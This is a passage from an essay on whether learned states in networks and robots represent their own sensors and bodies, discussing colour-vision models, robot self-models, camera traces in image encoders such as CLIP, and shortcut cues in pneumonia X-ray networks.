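An agent might also learn to distinguish its movements from changes in its sensors. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues point out in *Discovering space* (2018) that moving an eye towards an object can cancel the effect of the object moving away, but changes in the surroundings usually can't reproduce the effect of changing a sensor's sensitivity. *Grounding the Experience of a Visual Field through Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Laflaquière, 2018) applies the same approach to the layout of a sensor. Its simulated eye has nine regions, and the outer eight have a quarter of the central region's pixels. Each of eight eye movements shifts whatever was in one region into another. By estimating which inputs follow which, the agent can group the different patterns that one object produces at the centre and at the edge.

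None of this determines what the learned structure represents. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* also describes an agent that lives in a world of sounds and can compensate for changes in pitch. This agent develops the same kind of structure as the agent that moves a retina, though nothing in its world changes position. If the two agents represent different things, the difference must come from the worlds they are connected to or from how they use what they have learned.

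### Colour vision from an unknown eye

The rat's algorithm recovered little about individual sensors. *A Computational Framework for Modeling Emergence of Color Vision* (Kotani and Ng, 2024) obtained a much more detailed result by simulating an eye and a simple visual cortex. The eye has 256 × 256 cones, the receptors for colour vision, and each cone contains one of up to four pigments. The cones are most crowded at the centre, and activity in neighbouring cones reduces each cone's signal, an effect called lateral inhibition. The cortex receives only signals from the optic nerve, with no information about the type or position of the cone behind each one.

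Small eye movements make it possible to recover this information, because they pass the same scene over different cones. From the optic nerve signals $O_t$ at one moment, the cortex predicts the signals a moment later:

$$\hat{O}_{t+dt} = \Psi(\Omega(\Phi(O_t)))$$

Here $\Phi$ decodes the signals into an internal colour image, $\Omega$ shifts the image to allow for the eye movement, and $\Psi$ turns the shifted image back into nerve signals. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{O}_{t+dt}$ and the signals that arrive. If the cortex mistakes a cone that responds best to long wavelengths for one that responds best to medium wavelengths, it will tend to predict that cone's next signal wrongly, so correcting its estimate of the cone's type can improve its predictions. By the end of training, the cortex had accurate estimates of the cones' types and positions and of the strength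 of lateral inhibition.

Kotani and Ng measured the resulting colour vision by simulating a classic experiment on people. They showed the model two patches of light and adjusted a mixture of primary lights in one until it matched the other as closely as possible. The number of primaries needed to match every test wavelength is the number of dimensions of colour vision, which is three for most people. Eyes with one, two, three or four types of cone produced colour vision with the same number of dimensions. With three types, the dimensions appeared one at a time, the first after 700 training steps and the second after 1,200. The model also had to learn to fill in colours between cones, since each cone samples only one part of the spectrum. Without the network that did this, the model's colour vision had only one dimension in the test, even with three types of cone.

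With four sensor types, whether a fourth dimension appeared depended on the fourth type's pigment and the training images. With a pigment like a pigeon's, most sensitive at 506 nanometres, it appeared with every set of training images. The fourth pigment that some people have is most sensitive at about 545 nanometres, between two ordinary pigments at 530 and 560. It added a dimension only when the training images included artificial colours with the greatest possible contrast between the four types, so the number of sensor types a system can discover depends on the images it learns from. In photographs of everyday scenes, the fourth type's signals were presumably too easy to predict from those of the two types nearest it in the spectrum.

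Kotani and Ng also changed the simulated eye after training. They modelled a 2009 experiment that used gene therapy to give colour-blind squirrel monkeys a third pigment. The eye began with short- and medium-wavelength cones, and a long-wavelength pigment then replaced the original one in about 60% of the medium cones. The model's colour vision still had two dimensions immediately after the change, but it had three after more training on the new signals. The result was the same when the altered cones contained both pigments in random proportions, which gave the eye a continuous range of cone types. The number of colour dimensions in the model therefore corresponds to the number of independent sensitivities rather than the number of cone types.

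The designers had already built in much of this self-description. They gave the model five sets of adjustable numbers, which they call "neural buckets". Three hold estimates of the cones' positions, their colour types and the strength of lateral inhibition. The other two are for filling in colours between cones and for estimating eye movements. The designers also fixed the order of the steps, so the model first removes the effect of lateral inhibition, then assigns colours, then corrects the spatial distortion. The existence of different cone types was therefore built in, and the model learned the type of each cone. It also learned how many dimensions the types span, because each cone's type was stored as a long list of numbers that could have held more dimensions than the eye had. Philipona and colleagues' algorithm had no such sets of numbers set aside for properties of its sensors, which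 is one reason it learned less about them.

Still, these entries are among the best candidates for inclusion. The decoder uses each cone's entry to interpret its signal, and the entry can be wrong. Just after the pigment changes, the entries for the altered cones are out of date, and the resulting prediction errors cause the model to correct them. The entries therefore meet Harding's requirements of information, use and possible error. Strictly speaking, an entry is a stored number rather than a feature, since it isn't part of the network's activity on a particular input. The colours in the decoded image are features, but there is less reason to think they are about cones. The decoding is meant to remove the differences between cones, so that a red patch gives the same result wherever it falls on the eye.

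### Robots that model their own bodies

Roboticists call a robot's model of its own body a *self-model*. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with control adaptation, in which a damaged robot finds an effective way to move without first identifying the damage. Both can restore a robot's ability to walk, so recovery alone isn't evidence of a self-model.

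In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that learned a model of its own body. It recorded how its body tilted as it moved, then searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way. It chose its next movement to distinguish between the remaining candidates. When the experimenters shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and used it to find a new gait. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues, including Lipson, described a robot arm that used images from surrounding cameras to learn which points in space its body would fill at any combination of joint angles. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) instead describes a self-model that builds the robot's image from many small coloured blobs, called Gaussians.

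A robot can identify damage to its body without seeing itself. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), a robot with a lost or faulty limb walks with the gait designed for its healthy body while a motion sensor records how it moves. The method compares the recording with simulations of various kinds of damage. The engineers supply the laws of motion and the original arrangement of legs and links, so the robot has to identify only how its current body differs from the original.

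The camera-based methods have to separate the robot from whatever else is in view. Engineers can do this in advance with a model of the robot's shape, but this gives the robot part of what it is supposed to learn. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a robot viewing a scene with several bodies compares its internal readings with how each body in the image changes, and picks the one whose changes match those readings. It then learns a three-dimensional self-model from images of that body. However, a ready-made program first divides the image into candidate bodies, and the self-model covers only the body's shape, not its mass or strength. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025) defines a more general task, in which a system has to discover which body or bodies its signals control and what each can do.

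The robot could recognise its own body in this way without a description of it, such as an estimate of its height or the length of its arms. It would be learning which body is its own, much as Harry Potter might find out which name on the map is his. But a self-model needs measurements to guide an arm to a cup.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, show how hard it can be for a system to tell from inside whether its measurements are right. Their model represents a robot as coloured Gaussians attached to rigid parts, which turn around or slide along estimated joint axes. It can therefore draw the robot in a new posture and calculate where the end of its arm will be. In one experiment, they compared two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that differed only in their joint axes. They estimated one set from camera images and the other from measurements of the arm's end as the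 joints moved one at a time.

| Two models of the same arm | Axes from images | Axes from measured movements |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting the position of the arm's end | 34.19 mm | 2.49 mm |
| Average distance from the target according to the model | about 0.03 mm | about 0.03 mm |
| Average distance from the target when the arm moved | 7.636 mm | 2.280 mm |

The two models produced almost equally accurate images. On a white background, their scores on a standard measure of image quality differed by only about 0.55 decibels, and on a black background the worse model scored slightly higher. The robot could not have detected the problem by checking whether its plans reached their targets within the model, since both models passed that check equally well. For a simulated four-legged robot, the wrong axes matched the images better than the true ones at three of its twelve joints.

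This limit is less strict than the one metamers set. Chen and Tan had calibrated their cameras, so the images did contain information about real distances. But some errors in the axes changed the images very little, and learning from images didn't remove them. One part of the arm came closer to a strict limit because it was nearly a perfect cylinder of uniform colour, so the images hardly changed when it turned about its own axis. An operator had to describe what the part looked like so that the system could assign it correctly.

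On a real six-joint arm, the self-model's median error in predicting where the arm's end would be was 6.4 mm. A model that used the arm's nominal dimensions, after calibration, had a median error of 11.7 mm. But when the arm reached for targets without feedback, the nominal model had the lower median error on the 12 targets that both models completed, at 4.8 mm compared with 6.0 mm for the self-model. The self-model also relied on an external camera that tracked a marker on the arm, and the engineers had specified which joints were connected to which.

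Faults in a sensor can also damage the model of the body. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, added blur and noise to the images from which robots learned their self-models. The robots became worse at predicting their own shape, planning movements and recovering from damage. Cleaning up the images largely restored their performance, but the cleaning method included constraints that preserved the structure of the robot's body, so the designers supplied some information about the body to correct for the camera.

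### Controllers that adjust to a body

A controller trained on one body doesn't need an internal state that represents the body's mass, just as Perry's villagers don't need to represent their valley. When one controller has to work on many bodies, the right command depends on which body it is controlling.

One solution is to include a description of the body in the controller's input. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained separate expert controllers for about 1,000 simulated bodies, then trained a single controller to imitate them. The best version, trained on two billion steps of demonstrations, could also control a real humanoid and a real four-legged robot with various restrictions on its joints, without further training. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained one controller on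 50 designs, including 23 humanoids and 15 four-legged robots, and varied each design to produce up to 10 million different bodies in a single training run. *RecMorph* (2026) tested a shared controller on changes to the dynamics, geometry and arrangement of limbs that were not in its training, and also trained it on bodies with up to 30 limbs.

These controllers use information about their bodies, but that doesn't mean they have discovered it. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) examines a network that predicts the movements of several four-legged robots and has two internal states. The designers feed a description of the robot's body into one state at every step, and a map of that state's activity shows a separate cluster for each robot. The other state retains the robot's forward speed but loses most of the information about which robot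 it is. The clusters show that the first state keeps the information it was given, not that the network worked out which body it has.

Other controllers have to estimate the body from its behaviour. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot adapts to changes in its mass and in how far its joints can move. The system combines explicit estimates of the body with a latent one, a set of learned numbers with no assigned meanings. The performance of a controller that always assumed the standard body fell rapidly as the body changed. Across a wide range of these changes, the adaptive controller performed nearly as well as one that received the true values. When carrying 5 kilograms on its back, the robot kept its feet on the ground for longer in each step and pushed harder.

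An explicit estimate of mass that changes how a robot walks is another good candidate for inclusion, because it is about the robot's own body, the controller uses it, and it can be wrong. A latent estimate is harder to interpret. It might represent the robot's mass, the strength of its motors, or simply how hard the robot has to push.

A simple case shows why these are difficult to tell apart. Suppose a robot pushes itself straight up with a motor command $u$. If its mass is $m$ and its motors produce a force of $k$ newtons per unit of command, its upward acceleration is

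$$a = \frac{ku}{m} - g$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a robot with a mass of 12 kilograms and $k$ equal to 240, so that $k/m$ is 20. If someone puts a 3-kilogram load on its back, $k/m$ falls to 16. But $k/m$ also falls to 16 if the robot carries no load and its motors lose a fifth of their strength. Pushing upwards can't tell the robot which of these has happened. Swinging a leg in the air can, because weak motors would swing the leg more slowly, while a load on the back would make little difference.

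Choosing movements for the information they provide helps a robot learn about its own body. *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2026) trains a controller solely to move in ways that reveal the properties of the robot's body. A second network uses the history of these movements to estimate the robot's total mass and properties of each joint, such as the inertia of the motor's rotor. The experiments covered four legged robots.

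Even with the best movements, a robot can learn its mass only relative to the strength of its motors. If every part were 25% heavier and every motor 25% stronger, the robot would respond to every command exactly as before. For example, a 15-kilogram robot with $k$ equal to 300 has the same ratio of 20 as the 12-kilogram robot. Gravity makes no difference, because a heavier robot needs proportionally more force to hold itself up. To estimate its mass in kilograms, the robot needs an object of known mass or motors of known strength. A network can get this information from training examples in which engineers have supplied the true masses.

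Any such estimate also goes out of date. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* that a humanoid's parts wear out and its sensors drift over years of use. They treat calibration, body shape and the condition of sensors and motors as a separate part of the robot's state. This part stays fixed while the robot acts, and changes only over hours to months. They also found that existing safeguards for self-updating robots largely ignore updates to the body model. If a robot's motors weaken with age but its calculations still use their original strength, its estimate of its mass may become wrong even though its mass hasn't changed.

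### What relabelling leaves open

The robot's mass is an example of a general limit. A system can learn how many independent kinds of sensor it has and how their readings are related, but not what the sensors measure in anyone else's terms. For instance, a robot might have two light channels. Channel 1 reads 2 for a berry and 3 for a leaf, and channel 2 reads 6 for the berry and 4 for the leaf. Three different combinations of sensor and surroundings would produce these readings. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the energy of the light at 450 nanometres (blue) and 600 nanometres (orange).

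| Channel 1 responds to | Channel 2 responds to | Light from the berry | Light from the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 nm | 600 nm | (2, 6) | (3, 4) |
| 600 nm | 450 nm | (6, 2) | (4, 3) |
| 450 nm, with twice the sensitivity | 600 nm | (1, 6) | (1.5, 4) |

In all three cases, the robot can find that its channels are independent, since neither reading is a fixed multiple of the other. If it can assume that each channel responds in proportion to the light, it can find that the berry is one and a half times as bright as the leaf in channel 2. It can't find out whether channel 2 responds to orange or blue light, or whether channel 1 is receiving little light or is insensitive. More berries and leaves wouldn't help, because swapping the two wavelengths in any series of lights would produce the same readings if the channels were swapped too.

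Even less is certain if the robot's readings could have been recoded in any way. For example, an engineer could replace the two readings with their sum and difference, which would be 8 and 4 for the berry. The robot would still receive two independent numbers, but each would combine both channels. Kotani and Ng's model can assign types to cones because its designers assumed that each signal in the optic nerve comes mainly from one cone, with some inhibition from neighbouring cones.

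Their model has a version of the same ambiguity. It stores the type of each cone as a vector $C$. To convert a decoded colour $V$ back into that cone's signal, it multiplies the corresponding numbers in $V$ and $C$ and adds up the results, which gives the dot product $V \cdot C$. If one applied the same rotation $R$ to every cone's vector and adjusted the network that fills in colours to match, the decoded colours would rotate too. The signals would be the same as before, because

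$$(RV) \cdot (RC) = V \cdot C$$

The model's predictions would therefore be equally good for every $R$. The angles between the vectors stay the same, so the model can still learn that two cones are of the same type, or that two types are more similar to each other than to a third. But nothing marks any of the directions as red. To display the model's colours, Kotani and Ng had to fit a separate conversion from its internal vectors to the red, green and blue values of the original images. The cortex never had access to this conversion or to those images.

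A single lamp of known wavelength would solve the robot's naming problem. If an engineer shone an orange lamp on the robot and channel 2 responded, that would rule out the second row of the table. A lamp of known brightness at each wavelength would also settle the sensitivities. Outside a laboratory, someone could give the robot a list of common objects and the light they reflect, or train it on photographs from a labelled camera, as long as the labels are correct.

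The limit concerns what the robot can find out, which isn't necessarily the same as what its states represent. Suppose the robot stores an estimate of channel 2's sensitivity and uses it to interpret that channel's readings. If channel 2 responds to orange light, the estimate may well be about a sensor for orange light, even though nothing inside the robot distinguishes orange from blue. Similarly, people could think about water long before anyone knew its chemical composition. On this view, the robot's connections to the world can determine what its states represent even when its inputs don't reveal it.

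Whether the robot can detect an exchange of its two channels also depends on when the exchange happens. If an engineer exchanged them before training began, the robot would have nothing to compare the new arrangement with. If the exchange happened after training, familiar berries would read 6 in channel 1 and 2 in channel 2, and the robot's predictions would fail. The robot could detect the change and learn to exchange the readings back. But without other information about its wiring or surroundings, it couldn't tell whether someone had switched the channels or changed the colours of everything around it.

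## When a trace of the camera in a feature counts as representing the camera

An image encoder, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use, usually learns from photographs taken with many cameras. Each camera's lens, photosites and compression software leave slight marks on its pictures. If a probe can identify the camera from the encoder's output, the output contains a trace of the camera, but that is not enough for it to represent the camera.

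### What image encoders retain about cameras

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 encoders. Some had learned from labelled pictures, some from pictures alone, and vision-language encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP had learned to match pictures with text. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the make, model and settings each camera had recorded. They then fitted linear probes to predict this information from the encoders' output, and tested the probes on photographs by different photographers.

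The subject of a photograph can hint at which camera took it, since someone who photographs birds probably has a long lens. Ramos and colleagues therefore covered the middle 95% of each picture, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. In the corrected version of the study, they covered each picture after cropping it, so cropping couldn't change how much stayed visible.

There were nine makes of camera, so random guessing would be right 11.11% of the time. Probes identified the make with over 20% accuracy on every vision-language encoder, and over 30% on some. Accuracy didn't reach 20% on some of the encoders trained on labels, and didn't exceed 30% on any of those trained on pictures alone. The probes did better when the whole picture was visible, which suggests that a picture's subject helps to reveal the camera.

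A probe can find a trace that has hardly any effect on the rest of the output, so Ramos and colleagues also ran a test without one. For each photograph, they found the ten others with the most similar output and checked whether a smartphone had taken them. For one version of CLIP, 70.0% of these neighbours came from the same type of camera as the original (smartphone or not). For ViT, an encoder trained on labels, the figure was 53.1%, which is presumably close to chance. No part of the pictures was covered in this test, so some of CLIP's 70% may reflect what people photograph with their phones.

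To rule that out, the researchers photographed 730 scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one photograph of a scene and looked for the other among photographs of different scenes. Every encoder did worse when the photographs of different scenes came from the same type of camera as the starting photograph. Accuracy fell most for the vision-language encoders, in one case from nearly 100% to below 85%.

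The wrong photograph can rank first because similarity between outputs depends on both the subject and the camera. Suppose the right photograph scores 0.90 for its subject and a photograph of a similar scene scores 0.87. If a shared camera type adds 0.05 to the second score, the wrong photograph ranks first with 0.92.

In their object recognition tests, Ramos and colleagues varied the processing of the pictures, not the camera. They labelled each test picture by a vote among the training pictures whose encoder outputs were most similar to its own. In one condition, they compressed the training pictures of the right kind of object in the same way as the test picture, and all the others differently. In another, they did the reverse. Compression had a large effect on accuracy for some encoders, and sharpening and resizing had smaller effects. When they assigned the processing at random, accuracy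 was usually only slightly below normal. The trace therefore lowers accuracy mainly when it's correlated with the kind of object.

Training can reduce these traces. The encoders trained on pictures alone were the least affected by processing, and their training included versions of the pictures with randomly altered colours and blur. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style encoder with similar alterations, probes became much worse at detecting how someone had processed a picture and also, less consistently, at detecting the camera. The alterations can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another vision-language encoder, carries less information about compression although its training didn't include heavy alterations.

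### Lens fringes and hospital scanners

Researchers had found such traces before, usually when a network did suspiciously well at something else. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) wanted a network to learn about objects without labels. They cut two patches from a photograph and trained the network to identify which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They expected this to require recognising objects, since an ear is much easier to place if you know it belongs to a cat.

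But the network could use chromatic aberration to solve the task more easily. This effect occurs because a lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras it shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre. Edges then get green and magenta fringes, which show where a patch was relative to the lens. From the positions of both patches, the network can easily work out how they are arranged. Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they looked for patches with similar activity and found that some matches came from the same place in their photographs, regardless of what the patches showed.

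They then trained a network to predict a patch's position directly. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed the colour difference that produces the fringes, the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321. This rise is the best evidence that the fringes mattered, because any method looks better when judged only on its best tenth of images.

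To remove the fringes, they subtracted from each pixel its component along the direction $a = (-1, 2, -1)$ in red, green and blue. A greenish pixel of (100, 160, 100), for example, becomes a grey (120, 120, 120). Colours that differ only between green and magenta become, in effect, metamers, so the network also loses real differences between green and magenta things. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurs the colours but keeps the brightness sharp, which removes the fringes while preserving some of the colour patterns.

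In a second case, from medicine, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped reveal the hospital, but most other parts of the picture were enough on their own. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without a mistake. The researchers later found out that the two departments had scanners from different manufacturers.

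These networks were trained to identify hospitals and departments, so their success doesn't show that a network trained to detect pneumonia also identifies them. But identifying the hospital would help it predict pneumonia, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Zech and colleagues tested this by choosing sets of X-rays that differed only in the gap between the hospitals' pneumonia rates. They scored each network by the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

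| Pneumonia in the training X-rays | Score on new X-rays from the same two hospitals | Score on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9.9% at the NIH, 0.1% at Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Ranking X-rays only by hospital would score about 0.76 on either unequal set and 0.5 on the equal one. Training on the unequal sets therefore seems to have made the networks rely on the hospital, which did not help in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but together with the large gains at the original hospitals, they are good evidence of this reliance.

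### From reading out to representing

The subtitle of Ramos and colleagues' study asks what CLIP "knows" about your camera. To conclude from a successful probe that CLIP represents the camera, one would have to show that CLIP's output meets Harding's three requirements: it must carry information about the camera, a consumer must use that information, and the output must be capable of being wrong.

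The covered pictures and the paired photographs are good evidence that the trace carries information, since subject matter alone can't easily explain the results, but it's less clear what that information is about. Nearly all the phones used for the paired photographs were several years newer than the other cameras, so the trace might distinguish new cameras from old ones, or heavy processing from light processing, instead of phones from other cameras.

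*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states that a probe can read out information that a network doesn't use. For example, suppose a network's activity is the pair $(z, m)$, where $z$ depends on the object and $m$ on the camera. A probe can read the camera from $m$ perfectly, but if the next layer multiplies $m$ by zero, the camera doesn't affect the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as left over from earlier processing.

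This also happens in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in pictures. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity at the objects' positions, but replacing that activity did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activity did change the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. A property that probes can read can also account for little of a layer's activity. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that probes could identify the speaker from the upper layers of a speech recogniser with better than chance accuracy, although the speaker's identity accounted for very little of the activity in those layers.

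CLIP's camera trace isn't idle in this way, since it changes which photographs count as most similar. Whether that amounts to use depends on the definition. According to *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, a classifier $f$ with input $O$ uses a property $M$ if

$$P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(f(O) \mid do(M = m_2))$$

for some values $m_1$ and $m_2$. Here "do" means that someone sets the property instead of just observing it. Changing the camera does change the result of the search, so by this definition CLIP's similarity scores use the camera. But the definition is too generous for deciding what a feature represents. If a greasy thumbprint on a lens makes a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, then setting the thumbprint changes the output, and the classifier would count as using the thumbprint. A consumer uses information in the sense that matters here only if the information helps it do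 its job.

The camera trace makes CLIP worse at finding photographs of the same scene. It might have helped during training, if people caption phone snapshots differently from other photographs, but Ramos and colleagues didn't test this.

The possibility of error is hardest to establish. Suppose someone edits a phone picture to look as if an old camera took it, and CLIP's output changes accordingly. A probe trained to name the camera would now give the wrong answer, but the mistake is in the probe, because naming cameras is the probe's function. One could equally say that the encoder's output correctly reflects the picture's texture. Even for Yetman, who doesn't require the possibility of error, the trace would represent the camera only if it supported some robust behaviour towards cameras.

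A different consumer could change the answer. *Beyond Real or Fake* (2026) describes a system that judges whether photographs are authentic. Its encoder learns to give similar outputs for pictures from the same camera sensor and different outputs for edited versions of those pictures. The system uses the similarity to score how much a picture looks like a camera's unedited work. A high score for an edited picture is wrong, because the system's job is to detect edits. This meets all three requirements, at least for the general property of having come from a camera. Ramos and colleagues suspect that existing detectors of fake images, which use CLIP's output, depend on the same kind of trace. So the same activity in CLIP might represent something about a picture's origin when a fake-image detector uses it, but not when a program uses it to search for similar scenes. Harding's criteria allow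 for this, because they make representation relative to a task. Yetman objects that this makes claims about representation less general, but it seems right for an encoder that many programs share.

### Cue, disturbance and representation

A trace can therefore affect a network's output without representing the camera. It may disturb the output, as in the search for paired photographs, or the network may use it as a cue to something else, as the pneumonia networks used signs of the hospital. Those networks' mistakes in Indiana were about pneumonia, and they give no reason to think that any feature misrepresented a hospital.

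A network can use something as a cue and also represent it, just as a person who sees smoke and infers a fire represents both. A pneumonia network might have a feature that represents the hospital and raises the pneumonia score, or it might just have learned that a metal token of a certain shape raises the score. It would be easier to argue that a feature represents the hospital if the network used the feature for several purposes that had only the hospital in common.

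A feature would most clearly represent the scanner if the network used the feature's information about the scanner to interpret the rest of the picture. Mount Sinai stored the emergency department's X-rays with light and dark reversed, so that air looked white. A network might have a feature that responded to reversed pictures and made later layers treat white as air. If that feature were active for an ordinary X-ray, the network would mistake fluid for air because the feature misrepresented the picture as reversed. Zech and colleagues didn't look for such a feature, so this is only an example of what one would have to find.

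If a camera's lens enlarged the green part of the image instead of shrinking it, the fringes from chromatic aberration would point the other way. A network that always interpreted the fringes in the same way would then place patches on the wrong side of the picture. There would be a much stronger case that the network represents the lens if it first estimated which way this camera's fringes pointed and then used that estimate to place the patches. The learned estimates of cones in Kotani and Ng's model have a similar role.

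An intervention on the activity could separate these possibilities. Imagine a network that estimates distances from photographs taken with two lenses, with focal lengths of 1000 and 500 pixels. Most of the short lens's pictures show rooms, where things are typically about 4 metres away. A researcher photographs the same scenes with both lenses and calculates the average difference in the network's activity. She then gives the network a new long-lens picture of a chair at 2 metres and a car at 30, and adds that difference to the activity, so that it becomes typical of the short lens without any change to the picture.

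| What the altered activity does in the network | Estimate for the chair | Estimate for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because no later layer uses it | 2 m | 30 m |
| Disturbs the estimates | Wrong, in no useful pattern | Wrong, in no useful pattern |
| Acts as a cue to being in a room | 3 m | 17 m |
| Serves as an estimate of the focal length | 1 m | 15 m |

The row for a cue assumes that the network moves each estimate halfway towards 4 metres. If the network instead treats the activity as the focal length, halving the activity should halve every estimated distance. The car alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the estimates of 17 and 15 metres are so close. The chair would, because its estimated distance rises if the activity is a cue and falls if it is an estimate of focal length. In the second case, the activity misrepresents the focal length, and that error explains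 all the errors in distance.

The researcher would also need to add random changes of the same size, to check that they don't cause the same halving. Removing the trace would give further evidence. If the trace only disturbs the network, the network's estimates should stay the same or improve without it. If the trace is a cue, removing it should make the estimates worse on pictures like those in training, and better where the cue misleads, such as on pictures of streets from the short lens.

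### Buckner's artefacts

People can't see most of the marks that cameras leave, or some of the other patterns that networks use. An imperceptible change to a picture of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon. Many researchers thought such failures showed that networks had learned meaningless noise. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged this view with an experiment in 2019. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later defended the experiment against critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019).

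Researchers changed pictures slightly so that a network would misclassify them, then gave each picture the wrong label the network now produced. In the strictest version, the wrong label depended on the right one, so that, for instance, every cat was labeled "dog" and every dog "frog". To a person, the labels would look systematically wrong. But a new network trained only on these pictures could classify unaltered pictures correctly much of the time. It couldn't have learned this from the visible cats, which were all labeled "dog", so it must have learned it from the invisible changes. These changes therefore involved patterns that help to identify objects in ordinary pictures.

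Eric Wallace objected that the labels may only have passed on to the second network what the first had learned. Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but say it supports their point, because copying the first network's features would be useless unless those features worked on ordinary pictures. They also say they never claimed that every such failure comes from useful features, since some come from learning noise.

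A pattern can help with prediction without belonging to the thing in the picture. Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that some of these patterns may be *artefacts*, which arise from the interaction between the data and the way a system processes them. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of photography that nobody at the scene would see. It carries information about the light's position and brightness, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light.

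Buckner's other examples come from medicine and mathematics. On a cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest used to give him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura reliably indicated that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it wasn't a feature of the forest. The Gibbs phenomenon occurs when someone adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal that has a sudden jump. Close to the jump, the sum overshoots the signal by about 9% of the jump's height, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't remove it. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is, even though it gives the wrong height for the signal.

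Buckner takes seriously the objection that an artefact that reliably predicts something is a real pattern, and that calling it a processing error is arbitrary. Some birds have four kinds of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that people can't, and it would be wrong to dismiss these contrasts as artefacts just because they depend on the bird's eyes. He also accepts that what counts as an artefact depends on one's purpose. The director J.J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares because he liked the effect, so they aren't artefacts there.

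Useful artefacts are real patterns, as the objection holds, but that leaves open what they are patterns in. Green and magenta fringes are in the image file, and they indicate a position relative to the lens. The mistake is to take them for the colours of the object. Calling something an artefact is therefore best understood as saying what it shouldn't be attributed to. The contrasts in plumage are different from the fringes, because the feathers differ in how they reflect light whether or not a bird is looking.

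One way to detect artefacts, Buckner suggests, is to apply many different networks to the same data and see whether the same pattern appears. This could expose a quirk of one network, but it would not expose an artefact of the camera. Probes found traces of the camera in encoders of many designs, because all of them received pictures that already contained the camera's marks. Exposing such an artefact requires changing the camera while keeping the scene the same, as Ramos and colleagues did with their pairs of pictures.

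Buckner also suggests asking whether changing the pattern would change the thing it predicts. Treating the migraine wouldn't alter the forest, and moving a patient to another scanner wouldn't cure pneumonia. But powdering over a measles rash doesn't cure measles either, and the rash is still a good sign of the disease. Buckner allows that the requirement may be too strong for some sciences. The test works well for finding out whether one can use a pattern to control something, but less well for finding out whether the pattern is an artefact.

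### Whose camera it is

Even if a feature in CLIP represented that a smartphone took a photograph, it would represent a fact about the photograph's history. A historian can likewise tell that a picture came from an old plate camera without having such a camera or seeing through one. The phone was, in a broad sense, CLIP's sensor for that picture, since it turned the scene into the input. But the feature would represent the phone as the source of the picture, and nothing in the encoder would identify the phone as the encoder's own sensor.

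More detail about the camera wouldn't help, because the camera would still belong to someone else. *PRNU-Bench* (2025), for example, tests methods that identify an individual device, such as a phone, from slight differences between its photosites, after learning each device's pattern from five pictures.

A feature plausibly represents the system's own camera if it carries information about the camera currently supplying the system's input, and if the system uses it to interpret or maintain that input. For example, a robot might have a feature that responds to a scratch on its lens. If this feature leads the robot to ignore the scratched part of the image or request a new lens, the robot is using it in the required way. If the feature leads to the same behavior when the lens is undamaged, it misrepresents the lens.

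To test whether the feature represents the robot's own lens or scratched pictures in general, someone could show the robot a printed photograph taken through another scratched lens. When the robot turns its head, the scratch in the print moves across the camera image, while a scratch on the robot's own lens stays in the same place. A feature for the robot's own lens should respond only to the scratch that stays in place, while a feature for scratched pictures, like CLIP's trace of a phone, should respond to both.

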